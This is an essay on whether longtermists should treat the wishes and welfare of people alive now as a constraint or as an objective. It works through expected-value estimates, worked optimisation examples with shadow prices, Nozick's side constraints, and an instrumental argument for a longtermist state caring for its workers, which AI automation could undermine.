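# Longtermism and the wishes of people alive now: constraint or objective?

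## The longtermist argument and the claims of people alive now

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism roughly as the claim that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They distinguish it from more familiar calls to think ahead by its timescale. A government that plans for climate change or poverty usually plans over decades, perhaps a century. Longtermists think that effects thousands or even millions of years from now may bear on what people should do today.

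Supporters disagree about how much follows. Barrett and Schmidt (2022) write in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that weak longtermists regard the long-term future as *a* key moral priority, while strong longtermists regard it as *the* key one. More precisely, strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in many of today's most important decisions.

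Most people alive now also want work, health care, security and a decent life for their children. Meeting those wishes takes money and attention that could otherwise go to the far future, so a longtermist has to say what standing they have. The standard argument for longtermism already gives present people a place, though a rather small one.

### The argument

The longtermist argument starts from the claim that future people matter as much as present people. The online essay *Introduction to longtermism* gives the example of broken glass buried in a forest. A child might step on it in five years or in 500, and if the wound is the same, it is hard to see why the later one should be less bad. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, offer a harder test. Someone must choose between sparing one person torture in a decade and sparing two people the same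 torture in a century, and the choice has no other effects. They think it clear that one should save the two. Economists who discount future welfare year by year would disagree, though few moral philosophers do.

The next claim is about how many people may live in the future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley suppose that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, about a billion years from now, and that ten billion people live in each century. Surviving those ten million centuries would mean 10¹⁷ lives. An expected value weights each outcome by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of £300 is worth £3, and a 0.1 per cent chance of 10¹⁷ lives amounts to 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, expected lives. About eight billion people are alive today, so expected future people outnumber them by more than 10,000 to one.

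Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, reach the same figure, 10¹⁴, by a different method. They assume that humanity lasts about a million years, as a typical mammalian species might, and never leaves the Earth. They consider this figure very cautious. Their main estimate, which gives some weight to space settlement and conscious digital beings, is 10²⁴.

None of this would matter for action if the effects of today's choices soon faded. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the washing-out hypothesis, and they accept that it is true of many decisions. But they argue that the world has some persistent states, which tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the situation to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls about until it drops into a hole and stays there. Human extinction is one persistent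 state, and permanent control of the world by one regime, or by artificial intelligence with the wrong goals, may be another. Anyone who can change the odds of entering such a state can predictably change what comes after, even without foreseeing the details. Barrett and Schmidt add that future people cannot press their own interests in politics or markets, so it would be surprising if society were already taking every such opportunity to help them.

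### How the future outweighs the present

Suppose that a project lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a billion. With 10¹⁴ expected future lives, its value is

10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁵,

or 100,000 lives in expectation. The project also protects people alive today, and the same method gives their share: eight billion times one in a billion, which is eight lives. Nobody in this calculation counts for less than anybody else. Present people carry little weight in it because there are so few of them.

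Greaves and MacAskill compare the project with distributing insecticide-treated bednets against malaria, one of the best-proven ways of helping people in the near term. Bednets save a life for around $4,000. At that price, saving 100,000 lives would cost $400 million, so on these numbers the project does more good than bednets if it costs less.

Both inputs are in dispute. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing such risks. He opens with the version of the sum in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which uses 10¹⁶ lives. The number of lives might be smaller because humanity would face the risk of extinction again in each later century. If that risk stayed at 10 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to last about ten more centuries, and the expected future would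 contain about 10¹¹ lives. The one-in-a-billion project would then be worth 100 lives instead of 100,000. The larger figure therefore requires some real chance that the risk falls very low and stays there.

The size of the reduction in risk is harder still to pin down. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many lives, in expectation, $100 would add or save through three kinds of work, for three different assumptions about how many people are still to come:

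| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from artificial superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The same $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. In the most cautious column, the search for asteroids does far worse than bednets and pandemic work does slightly worse. (NASA's original asteroid survey did better, at 0.05 lives per $100, but it has already found most of the large objects.) Only work on artificial superintelligence (AI systems that greatly exceed human abilities in virtually every domain) saves more lives than bednets, and that estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume at least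 a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and judge that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The case therefore depends on an informed guess about one kind of risk, unless one takes a generous view of future population, which depends on the prospect of space settlement or digital minds.

Someone might accept both inputs and still object to multiplying them. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. They consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, though they tentatively conclude that it does not. The calculation also counts a life that never begins as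 a loss comparable to a death. Many philosophers deny this because they think morality is about making people's lives good, not about creating more good lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley answer that such philosophers should still be strong longtermists, because present choices can also affect how well future people live if humanity survives.

### What is best and what one ought to do

Even if the sum is right, it yields only a claim about value. Greaves and MacAskill therefore defend two theses. Axiological strong longtermism (axiology is the theory of value) is the claim that, in the most important decisions people now face, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim that in those decisions one *ought* to choose such an option. Both theses are about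 the results a decision-maker could reasonably expect from an option, not its actual results.

The "far future" in these definitions starts a long time from now, say a hundred years. The near future includes people who are not yet alive, such as someone born in 2060. So when longtermists weigh the near future against the far future, they group the eight billion people alive now with several generations not yet born.

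The theses also came to cover fewer decisions. In the 2019 draft of the paper, Greaves and MacAskill made their claim about a wide class of decisions and suggested that effects in the first hundred or even thousand years could often be little more than tie-breakers. The 2021 version is about the most important decisions, which they identify as how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career a person should choose. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, stress that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and leave open whether a more expansive one is true.

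One can accept the axiological thesis and reject the deontic one. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley illustrate this with a child who asks a passer-by to wade into a shallow pond and fetch her football. Her joy might outweigh the ruined clothes, so that wading in would have the best consequences, but the passer-by may still decline. He would be obliged to wade in if the child were drowning. They think the far future resembles the drowning case, because the benefits are so large and the personal sacrifices so small. Greaves and MacAskill likewise argue that very high stakes override minor constraints, but Mogensen rejects this step in *Staking Our Future*. The dispute matters for people alive now because their wishes might add little to the value of an outcome and still limit what anyone may do to bring about the best one.

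### Wishes, welfare and rights

"Present-day preferences" can refer to at least three things, which are easy to confuse. A government might, for example, propose to tax its citizens to build bunkers and stockpile food, so that some people would survive the long winter after a large asteroid impact.

What the citizens want can differ from what is good for them, and their rights depend on neither. Most of them might prefer to spend the money on hospitals, and would say so in a poll or at an election. But the stores would protect present people too, so citizens who underrate the danger might be better off with the project than they suppose. Even a farmer who supports the project and would benefit from it has a complaint if officials take her field without asking or paying.

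The sum above measures only welfare. In their central case, Greaves and MacAskill equate value with total welfare, and expected lives are a rough measure of it. The sum doesn't include whether anyone now alive wants the project or has consented to it, so a longtermist who thinks that wishes or rights matter in themselves must add them separately.

Wishes also cannot stand in for the other two. *Introduction to longtermism* observes that voters on the whole prefer a slightly smaller benefit soon to a slightly larger one a long time from now. That may give a government a democratic reason to favour the near term, but it does not show that the voters are right. Many people also want the world to go well after their deaths, and a full account of what present people want would include that.

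### Who has a stake

A stakeholder, in the broad sense used here, is anyone whose life a decision may make better or worse. This includes everyone alive at the time of the decision, including infants, foreigners and others without a vote, as well as people not yet born. Greaves and MacAskill also count any descendants of comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. They leave farmed animals out of their calculations to avoid comparing welfare across species.

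Future people clearly have a stake in what people do today. As The Conversation points out in a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, people today make the laws that will govern future people, build their infrastructure and take out loans that they will have to repay. But future people cannot vote, lobby, bargain or trade, as MacAskill says in a passage quoted in the review. Because they do not exist yet, they are in a worse position than earlier groups without political power, such as women who lacked the vote but could write and protest to win it.

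Present choices also affect which people will come to exist. Greaves and MacAskill note that any policy to limit climate change will alter the identities of those born later. There is therefore no fixed group of future people whose wishes we could try to predict. Future people's welfare is easier to estimate, since they will presumably need food, health and a habitable planet, but nobody knows what they would want from politics or religion in the year 3000. People alive now can state their wishes and insist on their rights, while future people are considered mainly through estimates of their welfare, which people alive now have to make for them.

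This may not trouble a philanthropist who is giving away her own money. It matters more for governments, and Barrett and Schmidt argue that the case for longtermism is more robust for institutions than for individuals, in part because institutions have greater power and their effects last longer. The United States federal budget for 2022 alone was about $6 trillion. But governments answer to citizens, so longtermism may conflict with justice, legitimacy and democracy. Barrett and Schmidt find these conflicts less obvious on closer inspection.

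A longtermist might regard the welfare and goodwill of present people as a means, because a stable society with public support is better able to protect the future. Citizens' wishes might instead set a political limit, so that a democratic government spends no more on the far future than its citizens are willing to pay. Present people's claims might also impose a moral constraint, based on rights or on prerogatives (permissions to give extra weight to one's own projects and relationships). Such a constraint would apply even where ignoring it did more good. Or their claims might be part of the aim, so that a gain to them adds to the total the longtermist is trying to increase and can be traded against gains to others. Some critics think nobody can say what a good long-run future would be without drawing on what present people value, which would make those claims inseparable from the aim.

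## How a constraint differs from an objective

A longtermist can count present people's welfare among the things she tries to increase, or she can set a minimum for it and try to improve the far future within that limit. The two policies may lead to the same decision today but to very different ones if the future turns out to matter more than she thought.

An objective is a quantity that a decision-maker tries to increase or reduce and will trade against other quantities. A constraint is a condition that any acceptable choice must meet, no matter how much breaking it would gain. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give the example of finding the cheapest healthy diet, where cost is the objective and the minimum amounts of each nutrient are the constraints. A diet with too little of one nutrient fails, even if it costs almost nothing and contains plenty of everything else.

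Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, adds a third category, the goal, between objectives and constraints. A buyer who wants the lowest price has an objective, one who must pay less than 500 Finnish marks has a constraint, and one who would like to pay less than 500 marks but could pay more has a goal. A government that promises to protect living standards may mean either a goal or a constraint, and citizens may not find out which until the promise becomes expensive to keep.

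### The two rules in symbols

Let P(x) be the welfare of present people under option x, and F(x) the value of the far future. Someone who follows the weighted-sum rule chooses the x that maximises

w·P(x) + F(x),

where the weight w is the amount of future value she would give up for one more unit of present welfare. Someone who follows the constrained rule chooses the x that maximises

F(x), subject to P(x) ≥ m,

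where m is the minimum, or floor. Under the weighted sum, a large enough gain to the future can make up for any loss to present people. Under the constrained rule, no gain can make up for a loss that takes them below m. But the constrained rule is less generous in one respect, because present welfare above the floor counts for nothing. Anyone who cares about that too can maximise the weighted sum subject to the floor.

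### A worked example

A society has 100 units of resources. It spends x of them on long-run safety and leaves the rest to present people, so that

P(x) = 100 − x and F(x) = V(1 − e^(−x/10)).

V is the most that spending on safety could add to the value of the future. Returns diminish. The first 10 units of spending secure 63 per cent of V, the next 10 another 23 per cent, and the 10 after that only 9 per cent.

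Suppose that the society maximises the weighted sum with a weight of 1, so that a unit of value counts the same whenever it occurs. One more unit of safety costs present people 1 and adds (V/10)·e^(−x/10) to the future. The sum is greatest where the cost equals the gain:

(V/10)·e^(−x/10) = 1, which gives x = 10·ln(V/10).

At V = 1,000, the society spends about 46 units and present people keep 54. At V = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 115 units, more than the society has, so it spends all 100 and present people get nothing. The last 20 of those units add only about 290 to the value of the future, or less than 0.03 per cent of V, but that is still more than the 20 units of welfare that present people lose. Present people get nothing at any V above about 220,000.

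Now suppose the society maximises future value subject to a floor of 80 on present welfare. More safety is always better for the future, so the society spends all 20 units the floor allows, whatever V is. That secures 1 − e^(−2), or about 86 per cent, of V.

| Rule | V | Spending on safety | Present welfare | Future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1,000 | 46 | 54 | 990 |
| Floor of 80 | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 865 |
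| Weighted sum | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 999,955 |
| Floor of 80 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 80 | 864,665 |

A V of 1,000,000 may be less extravagant than it looks. It makes the future worth 10,000 times everything that present people could have, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's ratio of expected future people to present people is even higher. The comparison is loose because V covers only what spending could secure, which may be a small part of the future's total value.

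### The price of keeping the floor

The floor leaves the future somewhat worse off, and economists measure this kind of loss at the margin with a shadow price, which is how much the objective would gain if someone loosened the constraint by one unit. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London give the example of a firm with a fixed stock of a raw material. The shadow price is what the firm would pay for one more unit, which equals the extra profit it could make.

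In the worked example, loosening the floor frees resources for safety. The shadow price is therefore the rate at which future value rises with spending when x = 20:

(V/10)·e^(−2) ≈ 0.0135·V.

This is about 13.5 at V = 1,000 and about 13,500 at V = 1,000,000. (Lowering the floor by a whole unit, from 80 to 79, gains slightly less, about 0.0129·V, because returns keep diminishing.)

The shadow price also connects the two rules. Mathematicians often solve a constrained problem by turning it into a weighted sum of the objective and the constraint, which they call the Lagrangian. Here it is

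F(x) + λ·(P(x) − 80).

If λ equals the shadow price, the society can ignore the floor, maximise this expression over every possible x, and still arrive at x = 20. Since 80λ is a constant, maximising the expression is the same as maximising the weighted sum with w = λ. A society that gave present welfare a weight of 0.0135·V would therefore make the same choice as a society with a floor of 80.

The weight matches the floor only while V stays the same. Suppose the society sets the weight at 13.5, which matches the floor when V = 1,000, and keeps it there. If V then rises to 1,000,000, the society will spend about 89 units on safety and leave present people with 11. To keep matching the floor, it would have to raise the weight a thousandfold. In that sense, a constraint acts like an objective whose weight rises with the stakes.

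One might try to avoid the problem by rescaling the objectives to a similar size before weighting them. Miettinen recommends this because the weights can otherwise be badly misleading. If the society divides present welfare by 100 and future value by V, and then weights the two equally, it spends about 23 units whatever the value of V, which leaves present people with 77 and secures 90 per cent of V. This is sensible in engineering, but in ethics it means that each future person counts for less the more of them there are, which contradicts a starting premise of the longtermist argument.

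A constraint can also have no effect on the best choice. Suppose that V is only 50 and the society maximises the plain sum of present welfare and future value, subject to the same floor. It would spend 16 units on safety even without the floor, so the floor changes nothing and its shadow price is zero. Boyd and Vandenberghe give the general rule, complementary slackness, that a constraint has a positive shadow price only if the best choice lies exactly at its limit. A longtermist who accepts a floor while she thinks the stakes are low has given up very little, and others cannot yet tell how firmly she holds it.

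If she thinks that breaking the floor would be wrong, she can learn that keeping it reduces future value by 135,000 units, regret the loss and still keep it. If she accepts the floor only for convenience, the same discovery gives her a reason to drop it. Suppose the floor avoids conflict with voters, which she values at 10,000 units of future value, and she otherwise cares only about the far future. With the floor, she loses about 0.135·V, the difference between spending 20 units on the far future and spending all 100. At V = 1,000 she loses 135 units and keeps the floor. Once V passes about 74,000, the loss exceeds 10,000 units and she does better without the floor.

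V can pass that point when only her estimate of the future changes, not the world. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population is ten billion times their most cautious one, so moving from the cautious estimate to the main one, with nothing else changed, multiplies her shadow price by ten billion. She can also weaken the floor without openly abandoning it. At V = 1,000,000, each unit off the floor is worth roughly 13,000 units of future value, so she has a strong incentive to conclude that present people need only 79 units, or to relabel some of the safety budget as spending on them.

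### Where weights and floors come apart

The equivalence between constraints and weights depends on the shape of the problem. Suppose that a society has only three options, written as (present welfare, future value):

(100, 0), (80, 40) and (0, 1000).

If each option lists present welfare first and future welfare second, and present welfare has a weight of w, then (100, 0), (80, 40) and (0, 1000) are worth 100w, 80w + 40 and 1,000. The compromise (80, 40) beats (100, 0) only if w is below 2, and it beats (0, 1000) only if w is above 12. No w meets both conditions, so no weighting of this kind selects the compromise. The society leaves present people with nothing when w is below 10 and does nothing for the future when w is above 10. A floor of 80 on present welfare rules out (0, 1000), so the society chooses the compromise if w is below 2.

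The difference is convexity. Roughly, a problem of this kind is convex if, for any two options, a mixture of them or something at least as good is also available. The worked example is convex because the society can spend any amount and returns diminish. The three-option case is not convex, because the point halfway between (100, 0) and (0, 1000) is (50, 500), and no available option is close to that. Real options often can't be mixed either. Half a system for deflecting asteroids, for example, may give no protection at all.

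The weights fail for a geometric reason. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023), a paper on a technique for mapping trade-offs, describes the weights as fixing the slope of a line. In this example, the decision-maker moves the line outward as far as the options allow and picks the last one it touches. The line through the two extremes, (100, 0) and (0, 1000), passes through (80, 200), far beyond (80, 40), so a line of any slope will touch one of the extremes last. Miettinen draws the same situation as a curve with a "hollow" that no weights can reach.

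All three options are Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative improves on them in one respect without being worse in the other. Miettinen proves that a decision-maker can find every Pareto optimal option by setting suitable limits, whether or not the problem is convex. Using weights is guaranteed to find them all only if the problem is convex. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) likewise shows that one can trace the full set of such options, including the part in the hollow, by changing the limits step by step.

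This limit applies to linear weights, but other objectives can select the compromise too. A society that multiplied present welfare by future value would score the three options 0, 3,200 and 0, and would choose (80, 40) without any floor. Choosing a compromise therefore does not show that someone accepts a constraint. Changing the options would be a better test. If (0, 1000) became (10, 1000), its product would be 10,000 and the society would switch to it, although present people would lose seven-eighths of their welfare. A society with a floor of 80 would still choose (80, 40).

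### Penalties, priority and limits that conflict

Any fixed penalty can be outweighed if enough future value is at stake, so even a large one is not a constraint, though it is easy to mistake for one. Suppose the society treats 80 as a goal in Miettinen's sense, and subtracts 100 units of future value for every unit by which present welfare falls short. In the worked example, the penalty keeps present welfare at 80 until V reaches about 7,400. At V = 1,000,000, the society accepts the penalty, spends 69 units on safety and leaves present people with 31.

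Someone who gives one objective lexical priority over another maximizes the first and considers the second only to break ties. A dictionary orders words in the same way, using the second letter only to separate words that share the first. No gain in the lower objective, however large, can make up for the smallest loss in the higher one.

Lexical priority for present welfare is much stricter than a floor. A society that adopted it would spend nothing on safety, even if a single unit could save humanity, because each unit spent makes present people slightly worse off. If the society gave lexical priority to the future instead, it would spend everything. Miettinen warns that less important objectives will very probably have no influence under such a ranking, because options rarely tie on the most important one. With a floor, the society protects present welfare up to 80 and then turns to the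 future.

The weighted sum gives neither side lexical priority, but at high stakes it can lead to the same choice as lexical priority for the future. Once V exceeds 220,000, the society that adds up value spends all 100 units on safety. It would still switch back if it learned that the last units of safety did nothing.

Circumstances may make a floor impossible to meet. If a failed harvest cut the society's resources to 70 units, present welfare could not reach the floor of 80 even with no spending on safety. The problem would then have no solution, and mathematicians would call it infeasible. *Adaptive Methods for Multiobjective Unit Commitment* (2025), a paper on scheduling power stations, adds that suitable limits become harder to choose as the number of objectives grows.

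Two reasonable limits can also conflict. Suppose the society adopts a second floor, for future people, of 90 per cent of V. Meeting it takes about 23 units of spending and leaves present people with 77, which is below their floor of 80, so the society cannot meet both. It could rank the floors and meet only the one it ranks higher. It could also keep the combined shortfall as small as possible, but it would then have to decide how many units of present welfare are worth one per cent of V, and it would again be trading present people's welfare against future people's.

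### Side constraints and the goal of fewer violations

The floor in these examples limits outcomes, since present welfare must not drop below 80, whatever the cause. Many moral constraints instead limit actions. The American philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A University at Buffalo course page gives his terms for two ways of taking rights seriously. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", the goal is to minimize the total number of rights violations. Nozick instead treated rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done".

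The two views differ when someone could prevent many violations by committing one. In an example from Pomona College notes, a sheriff could save several innocent people by killing another. If his goal were to minimise innocent deaths, he would have to kill. A side constraint would forbid the killing but let him save the others by any means that breaks no constraint.

Whether a longtermist treats rights as a constraint or an objective matters a great deal to present people. Suppose a lasting tyranny would violate the rights of 10¹⁴ future people, and a government could reduce its probability by one in a million by jailing 1,000 innocent critics today. Jailing them would prevent 100 million violations in expectation and commit 1,000, so a government that tried to minimise violations would do it. Under that objective, rights give present people almost no protection, because nearly all the people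 whose rights count will live in the future.

The University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019) raises a difficulty for this view by asking whether constraints are irrational. It seems that anyone who cares about a right should also care how often people violate it. Nozick's reply starts from the separateness of persons. One person may accept pain now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. Society is not a larger person who benefits in that way, so when officials sacrifice one individual for others, they use that individual for other people's benefit. Essential Scholars (2022) reads side constraints as protecting each person's capacity to shape a life according to a plan.

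The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds this argument too quick. A utilitarian does not have to believe in a social super-person. She can hold that it is rational to reduce costs overall, whoever bears them, and that prudence within a single life is a special case. Nozick also has to show that someone who imposes a sacrifice *wrongs* the person who bears it, which is more than showing that nobody has a duty to make sacrifices for others. Nozick left open, in a footnote, whether side constraints give way when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror". Many longtermists would count human extinction as such a horror.

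Even if the reply succeeds, it does not support a floor on welfare. Nozick's rights are negative: they rule out certain ways of treating people but guarantee nobody a standard of living. Officials who took 20 units from unwilling citizens might violate those rights even if present welfare stayed at 80. A drought could push welfare far below 80 without violating anyone's rights. Negative rights do have one practical advantage over floors, which the sheriff's case illustrates. A person can normally respect everyone's negative rights at once by not acting, while two floors may be impossible to meet together.

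### Three reasons for a constraint

The society in the worked example has only 100 units and cannot spend more, so it needs no reason to obey that limit. It could break the floor of 80, though, and longtermists who say they will respect such a floor may have any of three reasons in mind.

Longtermists may think it would be wrong to break a constraint that protects the wishes of people alive now. If officials seize a farmer's field for an asteroid shelter, she can complain that they wronged her. Her complaint does not depend on her neighbours' opinion of the project or on the chance that anyone will find out. Higher stakes do not weaken it, unless the constraint lapses above some threshold of catastrophe. She can usually lift the constraint by agreeing to sell.

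They may instead think that breaking it would be illegitimate, meaning that the decision-maker lacks the authority to do so. A minister might need a vote in parliament to order even an excellent shelter programme. A philanthropist who built the same shelter on her own land with her own money would need no such vote. Because the objection is to how the decision is made, citizens can remove it by approving the plan through a fair procedure, even if some of them, like the farmer, still have a complaint of their own.

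Or they may keep the floor only because they expect voters to stop them if they break it. Voters can remove a government, refuse to pay taxes or elect someone who will close the programme down. This reason rests on a forecast of other people's behaviour, so it loses its force if the forecast changes. It also leaves the longtermist free to try to change that behaviour, and the shadow price tells her how much future value she could give up to do so. At V = 1,000,000, she would give up as much as 13,500 units, at the margin, to lower the floor by one unit. She might use open argument, which is compatible with respecting the voters' authority. But hiding the cost of the programme in another department's accounts might use up less future value, and if fear of the voters is her only reason for keeping the floor, she has no objection to doing that.

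## Present welfare as a means to long-run goals

A longtermist state that did not fear voters or recognise rights might still feed, house and educate its citizens, because it would need their work. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *What Would a Longtermist Society Look Like?* (2025), a chapter of Greaves and colleagues' *Essays on Longtermism*. They consider how a society would run if longtermist thinking shaped its institutions as a whole, whereas longtermists usually ask what one donor or government should do next, given how everyone else behaves.

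### Strict and partial longtermism

In the chapter, taking a longtermist perspective means judging actions almost entirely by their expected effects on the far future, which is roughly strong longtermism. A strict longtermist judges everything this way. A partial longtermist gives the far future some priority but also cares about other things for their own sake, such as her family's comfort or her neighbours' health.

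Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think it implausible that a state and all its citizens would be strict longtermists. They find it more realistic that both would be partial longtermists, or that a strict state would govern people with mixed views. They imagine a partially longtermist society devoting 2 to 10 per cent of its resources to long-run goals, and a strict state devoting 10 to 85 per cent. Where a strict state fell within that wide range would depend partly on how badly its citizens' work suffered when it spent less on them.

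### Why a strict state would look after its workers

Preventing pandemics or deflecting asteroids takes researchers and engineers, who depend on farmers, nurses and teachers. People whose basic needs are unmet cannot do complex work, and Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar add that unhappy people are less productive. A state that cared only about the far future would therefore have reason to keep its workforce healthy and reasonably content, and to educate the children who will do the work later.

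Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar compare such a state with a firm in which future people are the shareholders and present people are the staff. In a passage quoted in van Hoek's critical essay *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar*, they observe that profit-maximising companies provide "high-quality office space, food, and entertainment for their staff". The companies do this because it raises returns to shareholders. Economists have a similar idea called the efficiency wage, in which a firm pays above the market rate because better-paid staff work harder or stay longer.

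Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar see no reason for a strict longtermist state to supply goods such as meals directly when people can buy them in markets. The state could use taxes and subsidies where one person's choices affect others. Daily life there might therefore look fairly familiar.

A small change to the worked example shows how much the argument can do. The society there had 100 units of resources however it treated its people. Suppose instead that its people have to produce them, and that they produce more when they live better. If the society spends c on present people, output is

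Y(c) = 100(1 − e^(−c/20)),

and whatever is left, Y(c) − c, goes to long-run safety. A strict state wants that remainder to be as large as possible. It raises spending on its people until one more unit brings in just one more unit of output:

5·e^(−c/20) = 1, which gives c = 20·ln 5 ≈ 32.

| Spending on present people | Output | Left for long-run safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 39 | 29 |
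| 32 | 80 | 48 |
| 80 | 98 | 18 |

A state that cut its people's share from 32 to 10 would leave less for the future, because output would fall by more than the state saved. This result does not depend on V, the most that safety spending could add to the value of the future. With a fixed stock of resources, the society that maximised the plain sum of present and future value left its people with nothing once V passed about 220,000. When people produce the resources, neither that society nor a strict state would go below 32, however large V became. The instrumental argument therefore counters the worry that very high stakes would strip present people of everything, without appealing to their rights or to anyone's sympathy.

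But 32 is also the most that a strict state would willingly spend, because each unit beyond that brings in less than one unit. A floor of 80 would leave 18 units for safety instead of 48, so a strict state that inherited one would want to remove it.

### People who do not produce

The formula treats the population as a whole, but a strict state would have reason to assess what it gets back from spending on each group.

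Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar accept that some people could lose out badly. In another passage that van Hoek quotes, they call it conceivable that a longtermist state would not fund palliative care or support long retirements. Palliative care eases the pain of seriously ill people, many of whom will never work again. Someone who retires at 65 may live another 25 years, and the money for her pension could pay for research instead. Her past work and present need count in the calculation only if they affect what somebody will do later.

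Present welfare might affect the long-run future indirectly, through people's work. A nurse may work badly if her father is dying in pain without treatment, and a young engineer may work harder if he expects a pension. A state could fund hospices and pensions for these reasons. But on this reasoning, a patient with no family, or whose family has also stopped working, would have a weaker claim to care than one whose daughter designs vaccines. The pension would also be insecure, because once the engineer retires, the promise of it can no longer make him work harder. The state would then have reason to keep paying him only if younger workers were watching how he was treated.

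The comparison with firms has a similar gap. A company can stop providing lunch for its staff when they leave, and in most countries someone else, usually the state, looks after people no company wants to employ. If the state behaves like a firm, nobody is left to look after them. Employees can also move to a competitor, so companies have to offer more than productivity alone would require. Moving to another country is usually much harder, and a state that valued its citizens' labour might make it harder still.

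What people want gets even less protection than their welfare. Suppose a biologist would rather write novels. If she does better research when she is happy, the state has a reason to make her happy at the laboratory but no reason to let her leave. The state might also find it easier to change what she wants than to give it to her. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar raise a related worry. They write, again as quoted by van Hoek, that a state that held dogmatically to longtermism "might indoctrinate its citizenry", which they fear would keep people from adopting better views.

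Even a strict longtermist has a serious reason to oppose indoctrination, because it can stop people from finding better views. A state that had trained everyone to agree with it could pursue mistaken ideas about the far future for centuries. If a state were somehow certain to have the right views, this objection would no longer apply, but most people would still think that indoctrination wronged the citizens whose minds it had shaped.

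### A longtermist state with reluctant citizens

A strict state might well govern people who are not longtermists. A second reason for such a state to look after them, according to Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, is that it needs to stay in power. If its citizens are poor and resentful, they may vote it out or rebel, which would end its long-run projects.

This reason covers some people whom the productivity argument leaves out. Pensioners produce little but vote in large numbers, so a government facing an election might fund their pensions even if output would not change. A hospice might survive because voters expect to need one. But the protection depends on political power, so it does little for a small, disliked minority and nothing for foreigners whom the state can safely ignore.

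In an online exchange with the authors, van Hoek objected that the chapter's fifth section separates the state from its people and has the state pursue long-run goals while managing the people's preferences as constraints. The argument about staying in power supports part of that reading. A state that keeps its citizens content so that they will not remove it treats their preferences as a limit on what it can do. This is the weakest kind of limit, since the state would avoid it if it could.

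Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar raise the dystopian possibility of a coercive longtermist state ruling over people who do not share its views. Cotton-Barratt replied to van Hoek that he was criticizing a view they had not expressed. He conceded that what they wrote may have been compatible with that view, and he wished they had discussed the danger at greater length. He also agreed that even a strict longtermist society would need to preserve something like its ability to learn from events and repair its mistakes.

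A state that may be wrong about the future also has an instrumental reason to keep citizens who can point out its mistakes, including those who contribute little to output. A retired physicist with time to read government reports might be more useful here than a busy engineer. But this only gives the state reason to protect the physicist's freedom to criticise and keep her well enough to write, so it could still leave her cold in winter.

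### If people are no longer needed

Hadshar is no longer sure that the chapter's conclusion is true. In the same exchange, she said that she had not read the chapter for several years, and she restated its claim more narrowly as saying that, within a particular longtermist frame, it is still rational to spend on near-term ends for instrumental reasons. She had become more worried that AI would make humans "instrumentally obsolete", which would weaken those reasons a lot, and she mentioned the "intelligence curse" as an example of this kind of problem.

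Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out this idea in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the resource curse, in which many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor and badly governed populations. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' earnings has reason to build schools and roads, because educated people who can get to work earn more. A government that can live on oil revenue has much less reason to do so. Drago and Laine argue that AI capable of replacing human labour would put powerful governments and companies everywhere in the position of the oil-funded government. They could get more from investing in machines than in people, and ordinary people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

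Drago and Laine write about governments and firms that want money and power. A strict longtermist state has a more admirable aim but the same incentive, because it also values present people only for what they help it achieve.

In the production example, suppose that AI takes over many jobs and reduces the most that people could produce from 100 units to a. The state's best level of spending on them becomes

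c = 20·ln(a/20),

or zero if a is 20 or less. It spends 18 units on its people when a is 50 and 8 when a is 30. Once a falls to 20, it spends nothing, although people could still do some useful work, because even the first unit spent on them would bring in no more than it cost. Economists sometimes point out that people can find work even when machines are better at every task, since the machines cannot do everything at once. The example suggests that this would not be enough to protect them. To a strict state, people are worth supporting only if they produce more than they cost.

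AI might have the opposite effect if it makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. If a rose to 200, the state would spend about 46 units on its people. The same technology could therefore strengthen the instrumental argument for years and then undermine it. Citizens whom the state treated generously in the first period would have no assurance that it would do so in the second.

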